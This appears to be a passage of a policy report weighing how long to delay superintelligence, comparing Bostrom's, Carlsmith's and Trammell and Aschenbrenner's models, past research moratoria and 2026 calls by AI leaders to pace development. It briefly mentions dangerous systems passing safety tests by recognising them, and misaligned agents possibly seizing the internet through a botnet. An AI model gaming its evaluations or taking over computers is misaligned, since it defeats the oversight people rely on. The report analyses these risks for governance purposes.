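The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. An early launch is better if progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low and further waiting gains little, or if it is very slow, because people die during the wait while safety hardly improves. From a starting risk of 50%, fast progress means launching after 1.7 years at a risk of 1%, while the slowest progress in the table means launching today at 50%.

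In the 10% row, the launch goes ahead at an extinction risk of 19%. Waiting another ten years would cut that to about 6%, but under Bostrom's assumptions about 22% of the people now alive would die in that time. The delay is therefore a bad choice for someone who counts only the living, but an excellent one for someone who also counts future generations, because it removes 12 points of extinction risk and adds perhaps one point of background risk.

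Bostrom also varies what people value. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under each set of assumptions. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait varies much more. It goes from zero to 29 years when people discount the future by 3% a year, back to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and to 4.4 years if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

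Individuals would disagree too, because the old, the ill and people whose lives are going badly have more to gain from an early launch. Someone with ten years to live has an m₀ of 10% and, in the 10% row, would launch at a risk of 48% instead of 19%, so a safety policy should not leave the launch decision to one elderly ruler.

### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

In the models so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will fall unevenly, because researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. The next model therefore separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its arrival and its full deployment.

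In one scenario, AGI already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, but the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 26%.

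In another scenario, AGI would arrive in five years, but developers can speed it up. With the same starting risk, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause is also shorter if the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is near. In the first scenario, with a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

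The advice to hurry depends on assumptions about how fast safety researchers can make progress, but institutions work to a different timetable. A pause of 1.3 years is half the time California took to get from a public warning to a law in force, and it is too short to develop most of the verification methods that rival governments would need. Hurrying to AGI would give laboratories a better system to study but leave governments less time to prepare. If much of the risk is societal, it might be best to approach AGI slowly and have most institutions ready before it exists. Bostrom's model can't be used to settle this because it has no separate term for institutions. It also assumes a perfectly executed pause, although Bostrom lists many ways in which a real one could backfire.

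### What tests are worth

If the launch date is fixed in advance, nothing people learn along the way can change it. Bostrom therefore also models a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the new system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

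Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Ignoring the safety work done by then, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Such a test separates terrible systems from passable ones, but it barely distinguishes a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, since they pass 90% and 80% of the time.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they delay the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years after AGI, while the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker is better off in both cases because safe systems are launched early and dangerous ones are delayed.

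These gains require accurate tests and, as Bostrom points out, people willing to act on the results. If dangerous systems recognise the tests and behave well in them, a policy of launching after several passes could be worse than a fixed delay.

### Would the launch date ever arrive?

A rule that counts only the living seems to postpone launch forever if it is recalculated every year. Suppose it gives a wait of three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, so the average person again has 40 years left and the rule again gives three years.

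Bostrom's formula largely avoids endless delay, because it sets the level of risk at which to launch rather than a date. In the 10% row, the wait from a risk of 50% is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45% and the formula gives 8.4 years, so the launch date hasn't moved. The date keeps receding only if the risk fails to fall. In that case k, the assumed rate of decline, was too high, and correcting it raises the threshold. If a year's work showed that the risk was falling by only 1% a year, the formula would favour launching at once, at a risk of about 50%. That may be a worse flaw than endless delay, because finding that safety research is failing would become a reason to stop waiting.

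Bostrom sees two ways people might postpone forever. They may fear an immediate danger far more than a distant one, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, so that each new group has its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

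### Carlsmith's break-even rate

Carlsmith weighs the value of one more year of delay, a calculation that needs no launch date. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile to someone who cares about the survival of civilization if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares about the lives of people today, it would have to cut that risk by about 1 percentage point.

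Carlsmith thinks that progress of this size would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also considers it a glaring moral omission to leave future people out of such a decision. If they are included, the low end of the range matters most, and a delay of several years looks justified under many assumptions.

Part of the disagreement with Bostrom is about the death rate rather than ethics. Bostrom assumes 40 years of remaining life, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. That is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But Bostrom's waits are probably too short, even on the person-affecting standard.

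Carlsmith's calculation also weakens the case some supporters make for a pause. If the risk from AI were already as low as 1%, another year of work could hardly reduce it by a full percentage point and might not reduce it by even a tenth of one. Requiring a formal proof of safety before ending a pause could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. The background risk may also rise during a delay, for instance if weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and that would raise the break-even rate.

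### The case for moving faster

In all these models, a slower approach gives people more time to reduce the transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from state risk instead, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their first model, the yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk over all time is the area under its curve:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

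The second form adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so moving faster means spending less time at every dangerous level. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year throughout a stretch of technology, crossing it in 20 years carries a total risk of 18%, while crossing it in 10 years carries less than 10%. Stopping halfway is the worst choice, because the 1% annual risk then continues until a catastrophe happens.

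This helps only if a safer period lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can produce one. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they give up more for safety. Risk may rise and then fall with development, as some kinds of pollution have. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner, and expecting a richer future makes people more careful now.

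One of their own examples shows how the argument can fail. Suppose safeguards improve on a fixed schedule that does not speed up when technology does:

δ = A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)²

If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is finite and civilization may survive, but if it grows like (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The case for acceleration depends on the assumption that policy keeps up.

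The argument also changes when the act of developing something creates the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by letting the yearly risk grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on total risk, so ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are as dangerous in one year as in ten. If ζ is above 1, running experiments together is riskier than running them in sequence, and faster progress adds danger unless better policy offsets it. The second case seems closer to AI, since developers who build several generations of models in a year have less time to learn from each.

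Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern a speed-up of technology as a whole, so they do not support accelerating AI while vaccines and institutions stay where they are. A newer version of their paper claims, more cautiously, that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Stagnation is therefore not typically the safest choice, but the result leaves open whether AI is already moving faster than the safest rate.

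### The missing number

Every model here depends on how fast the risk falls with time, but none of them establishes that rate. Binder assumes a value for k, Bostrom tries values from zero to 99% a year, and Carlsmith relies on a judgement that the early gains will be large enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need the same information in another form, namely how danger changes when technology and policy advance together.

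Existing forecasts are too coarse to show how much the risk falls with each year of waiting. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert and the median superforecaster differed by 2.6 percentage points on the risk of extinction from AI, while Carlsmith's break-even rate may be as low as 0.1 points a year. It would be more useful to ask the same forecasters for the chance of catastrophe if developers deploy superintelligence in 2028, and the chance if a verified halt postpones it until 2030. Half the difference would be the yearly fall in risk they expect from waiting, including any change due to its effect on institutions. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether informed people expect delay to reduce the risk by a tenth of a point a year, reduce it by ten points a year, or raise it.

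## What earlier moratoria and postponements were used for

The timing models assume that people use extra time to reduce risk. We can check this assumption against four cases. Biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014, an open letter asked AI developers to stop in 2023, and the European Union postponed its strictest AI rules in 2026. For each case, we look at who stopped or postponed what, for how long, what they produced in that time, and whether it lasted.

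### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

In April 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University met a small group of leading scientists to discuss the problem. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. Other biological research continued. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early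 the next year, so the pause began with a task and an approximate end date.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim can only cover open research. The organisers kept biological weapons off the meeting's agenda, and the Soviet Union was setting up the secret programme that became Biopreparat at the time.

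About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The original pause had lasted seven months. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to the NIH guidelines of 1976, which bound anyone who took NIH money. By then a laboratory in Alabama had bred a strain of *E. coli* that was weak enough. Breeding it took far longer than people at Asilomar had hoped.

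NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially starting in 1979, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. The guidelines still exist in amended form, probably because NIH could loosen them without abandoning them. No one knows whether they prevented an accident, since the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

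The moratorium also came before much money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was in force. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A request to stop might have met more resistance a few years later.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The gain-of-function research that concerns regulators makes a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible in order to study it. In October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives the purpose as allowing time to assess the benefits and risks. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, according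 to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to end the pause in 2015. It lasted 38 months, until December 2017. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, carried out the risk assessment, and a federal advisory board made its final recommendations in May 2016, concluding that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. Officials took the next 19 months, half of the pause, to turn that advice into a policy and then a working procedure. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH let ten of them continue under exceptions.

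Laboratories had kept too few records of human error for Gryphon to estimate how often accidents happen. Its assessment could therefore identify which experiments were riskier than others, but not how risky any of them was. A three-year pause could have been used to start collecting records of human error.

The procedure that came out of the pause required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before funding them. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, an official count from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects, two of which the pause had interrupted. The department's advice did not bind the agency funding the work, and at the time of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NIH had referred every proposal HHS had reviewed, according to The Hill's *HHS policy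 for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

There may have been only four reviews because hardly anyone proposes such experiments, or because the funding agency, which decides what to refer, seldom examines proposals closely. The published record isn't enough to tell, and a later GAO audit found that the department does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

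The arrangement did not last either. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, but as it took effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and a new halt to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The same order also required the new rules on DNA screening, which were even later.

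The 2026 policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines dangerous research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This closes a loophole for new pathogens, which the list didn't cover. But critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) argue that the ban could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Twelve years after the first pause, American officials and scientists still disagree about the question it was meant to answer.

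### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) records that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. It also called for the pause to be verifiable, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not say how verification would work.

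No laboratory announced a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom". Over the following year, developers kept building models, but governments and companies also set up much of the present AI governance system.

| Period | Institutions and rules | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | Britain commits £100 million to an AI taskforce | Google says it is training Gemini |
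| July to September 2023 | Leading companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy | Anthropic releases Claude 2 and Meta releases Llama 2 |
| October to December 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI; Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo; Google releases the first Gemini models |
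| January to March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the AI Act | Anthropic releases Claude 3 |

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and founded a competing developer, xAI, which released its first model that November. Few models clearly surpassed GPT-4 within the year, but this is weak evidence of restraint, since rivals needed months to catch up anyway.

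The letter may have helped bring about what the middle column lists. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and the Future of Life Institute itself conceded that no pause had happened but pointed to a year of momentum. But much of this was already under way. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the British government had announced plans for its taskforce earlier in March. ChatGPT, then four months old, was already alarming and impressing people. In May, the heads of the leading companies signed the separate statement on extinction. Nobody can observe 2023 without the letter, so any estimate of its share of the credit is a guess.

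The case shows only that institutions can grow quickly without a pause, at least when they start from almost nothing. It provides no evidence of what laboratories and governments would have done with a six-month delay, because they never had one.

### The European Union postpones its own rules

The AI Act postponement paused regulation while AI development continued. It therefore tests whether institutions use extra time well, but it does not keep the demands on them from growing.

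The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, had another year.

Companies need technical standards to know what compliance involves. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to officials, gives a new deadline of August 2026, the month by which companies were supposed to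 comply. It attributes the delay to the technical novelty of the work, the need for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025, the standards bodies tried to speed up their work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experienced experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The next month, as Euronews (2025) reported, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the amending law was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules were due to apply.

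| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. It says that applying the rules on time would have raised costs too much. This is a fair point, because a company can't easily prove compliance to an authority that hasn't been set up yet.

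So far the extra time has produced little. The first of the standards, on how companies manage quality, came out in July 2026, the same month as the postponement, so its drafters must have done nearly all the work before the law changed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a fundamental step. The EU formally recognised it in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

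It was then the only harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias among those still unfinished in July. The risk management draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. The first new deadline is still a year away, so it is too early to call the postponement wasted. However, most of the standards look set to miss the October target of finishing by the end of 2026.

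The postponement will also have effects after it ends, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems. However, the amending law also added bans, including one on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and it kept the separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules matter most for transformative AI, but as of October the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. Developers rely on a code of practice instead.

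### Which conditions went with useful results

Successful pauses may not all have worked for the same reasons, but four features that plausibly helped are a defined task, a small community, a deadline, and someone with the authority to end the pause.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | 2023 letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Yes | Yes | Only in outline | Yes |
| Small community | Yes | Yes | Few developers, but rivals | No |
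| Deadline | A meeting in early 1975 | An expected finish in 2015 | Six months | Yes, repeatedly moved |
| Authority to lift the stop | Informal, then NIH | US government | None | Parliament and member states |
| Result | Guidelines still in use | Four projects reviewed | No pause | One harmonised standard by October 2026 |

Deadlines seem to do little by themselves. Even the EU, which set the most formal ones, postponed them when the work was late. Formal authority is not enough either. The US government fully controlled its funding pause and still took 19 months to act on its advisers' recommendations. Still, when the participants are rivals, a pause may need some authority to begin. Berg's letter to biologists succeeded without it, but an AI company in 2023 risked losing a market to competitors, not just a publication.

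A defined task looks more useful, but the AI Act had one too. The outcomes may have differed because of who wanted the delay to end. Berg and his colleagues were eager to resume their experiments and could do so only by agreeing on precautions, so the researchers held up by the delay could also finish the work needed to end it. The funding pause held up the virus researchers, but officials controlled its last half. Under the AI Act, late standards gave companies more time before they had to comply, and some of those companies help write the standards. If this explanation is right, a pause in AI development should end when an outside body judges that specified safety work is complete, because developers impatient to restart would have a reason to declare success too soon.

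That is only a hypothesis, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and there are just four cases, one of which never became a pause. The cases also differ in much else, including the decade, the money involved and how dangerous the technology actually was. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium also fits the hypothesis poorly, since a handful of governments with a clear negotiating task let it collapse.

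The sample is also biased toward successes. People remember Asilomar because it went well, and few historians write about calls for a moratorium that everyone ignored. "Useful result" here also mostly means an output, such as a guideline or a standard. A fairer test would start from a list of every proposed moratorium in a field, including the forgotten ones, and record what each was meant to produce before looking up what happened.

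## Whether slowing AI would raise readiness or erode it

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began publicly asking for ways to slow AI down. Their support makes one more plausible than it was in 2023. Whether a slowdown would leave the world readier depends on how people used the time and what got worse in the meantime.

### The calls of 2026

On 28 July, employees of AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,134 signatories, later 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort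 to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI, or "brakes" in Carlsmith's terms. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and that in it the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now.

In September, Amodei did ask. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up its own development. The other is July's break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months, a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay proposes three steps:

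1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised evaluators similar access. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns become common until developers establish shared safety standards. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying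 humanity a "hoax", though in the same month his government agreed to the dialogue with China on "super intelligence".

Agreeing to slow down may also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI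 & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that bound every developer would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need to make agreements with their rivals. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called for a national testing law that could block unsafe models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

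In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day wait, if applied throughout the acceleration, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

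Critics disagree about whether Amodei is asking for too much or too little. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accuses him of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Over six generations of models, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the wait to cost much.

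### What extra time could buy

Many preparations take time, however urgently people want them. The table gives expected dates for some that governments and engineers have begun or proposed.

| Preparation | Expected date |
|---|---|
| American DNA screening policy takes full effect | October 2027 |
| European rules for high-risk AI apply | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 |
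| WHO Pandemic Agreement enters into force | About the start of 2030 |
| Chips that report their own workload are in wide use | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |

If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrived in mid-2027, all five would be too late. A two-month delay would not change that, but a three-year delay would leave only the chips unfinished. Several of these dates have already slipped, so a three-year delay would probably achieve less than this. A delay of a few weeks can help a laboratory finish its tests, but legislatures and treaty negotiators need years.

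Safety researchers would also use the time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland also expects more time to help, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

Slowing the development of frontier AI would not necessarily take away the AI that people already have. Existing models can find software flaws, write proofs about code and forecast events, so defences could improve while the most capable models advanced more slowly. Carlsmith argues that using limited AI to lower other dangers strengthens the case for delay. This works only if the rules of the slowdown permit such uses. A halt that switched off large numbers of chips would also take computing power away from defenders.

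People also learn by living with AI. A bank that has used AI agents for two years has seen many of the ways they fail, and its customers have learned which messages to distrust. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that a slower pace would give an already fragile society a chance to adapt. Edward Hughes, who signed the July statement, adds that people need time to understand how large numbers of people use advanced AI together. But years of watching weak agents make harmless mistakes may also lead someone to trust a stronger one too much.

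### Overhang

Bostrom and Carlsmith both warn that a poorly implemented pause could backfire. One danger Carlsmith names is overhang, the hardware or algorithmic progress that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Suppose that trend continues through a three-year pause on larger training runs, while the available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025. Algorithms would become about 23 times as efficient, and developers would have about 16 times as much computing power. Together, these gains could make the first run after the pause effectively about 350 times as large as the last one before it. Institutions that had adapted to the old models would face several generations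 of progress at once.

Both growth rates would probably fall in a real pause. Companies would have less reason to buy chips, and Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly with fewer researchers and less computing power for experiments. Much also depends on how the pause ends. If regulators doubled the permitted size of training runs every three months, developers would need about two years to use up a 350-fold overhang. Carlsmith prefers this kind of gradual increase, with safety standards at each new level, to a single pause after which the race resumes. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that collapses or expires, but a weaker objection to one that regulators lift gradually.

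### Careless rivals and lost leads

If careful developers stop and others don't, people who take safety less seriously may take the lead. Using the eight-month estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Preventing others from catching up would take surveillance strict enough to find every secret project on algorithms, which would itself be frightening.

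But those figures also mean that an agreement on chips could provide years of extra time. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Those years would also be the most valuable for safety research. The problem is easier within one country, where a government can outlaw dangerous work and punish offenders.

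Democracies that slowed down might also lose their lead to an authoritarian government, which could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly for this reason, and Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off. The leader could lose its advantage even if both sides kept an agreement to slow down. To approve a new model, an international body might need to examine the developer's most sensitive methods, and the leading country would expect them to leak to its rival. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on a freeze than on how to end one, which would make the freeze more likely to collapse suddenly.

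Lifland answers that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years safety work will take, so protecting the lead can't replace an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This answer is convincing for someone who shares Lifland's view of how long alignment will take, but someone who expects it to take only a year has more reason to protect the lead.

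### Power in fewer hands

Carlsmith's most prominent concern about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or block models without controlling them, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral body they trust to do this. Governments might instead merge their AI projects into one, or let a dominant country impose the limits by force. Either could give very few people extraordinary power.

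Racing can also concentrate power, because the winner might gain overwhelming military superiority. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving emergency powers an expiry date. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei made a related argument in August, rejecting as a false choice the idea that regulation must concentrate power and only widely distributed AI can keep it in check. Courts, for example, can decentralise power if they can overrule the executive, but building such safeguards takes time. A slowdown that governments organised in a panic would be the most likely to lack them.

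### Spent credibility and a worse world

A slowdown that seems needless could make the next one harder to get. If governments held AI back for a year and nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that the danger had been imaginary, even if the slowdown had prevented a disaster. Carlsmith worries about efforts that cause backlash or polarisation without making anyone safer.

The public did not lose patience in this way after the 2023 letter, but companies ignored the letter's request, so people gave up nothing. They would judge a real slowdown more harshly because it would delay medicines and reduce profits.

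The world could also become more dangerous during a slowdown, for instance if a new leader withdrew from a predecessor's agreement. Carlsmith sees the growing biological danger as a reason to pause earlier, if at all. Holding back the frontier would also limit the abilities that open-weight models later match. But if the slowdown did not cover the developers of those models, they could catch up with a frozen frontier in about half a year, based on their present lag in cybersecurity. The adaptation window would then close, so a slowdown meant to give defenders time must also cover them.

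### Waiting for visible danger

Extra time does little to help institutions that prepare only once they see danger. The United States took about 25 years to get from the synthetic poliovirus to a DNA screening policy with outside checks, and it isn't obvious that another year would have helped. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. More time would help an institution that is merely slow, but it wouldn't give one that hasn't started preparing a reason to start.

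A slower approach could supply that reason by giving people more warnings like the break-in at Hugging Face, which helped prompt both Amodei's essay and California's lawsuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models at a certain level of ability cause four alarming but survivable accidents a year. People would see only one accident before facing something more dangerous if developers passed through that level in three months, but four if it took a year. Slowing AI while it is still far below that level would produce fewer warnings, so this reply supports a slowdown near that level more than a very early one.

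### When to slow down

Much of the 2023 debate was about timing. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in them to learning human psychology from bacteria. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), saying that alignment research depends on feedback from capable models. Others thought people had dismissed slowing too quickly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued that the first guess about whether to slow AI should be a strong "probably", and that the idea deserved much more thought.

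Lawmakers can design an inspection system, and engineers can develop verification devices, without a superhuman model to study, so the objection that early models taught researchers little is weaker when the aim is readiness. But few lawmakers and engineers were working on these tasks in 2023, and a pause would not have guaranteed that more would start.

A developer can also slow down alone by "burning a lead", which means using its advantage over rivals for safety work until they catch up. This needs no treaty and creates no new authority, but a company three months ahead gets at most three months for this work before it falls behind. Carlsmith points out that companies may race to gain the lead they intend to burn, which speeds up everyone else.

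A third possibility is to stop when AI reaches human level, which is often the best option in Bostrom's models. Lifland instead wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

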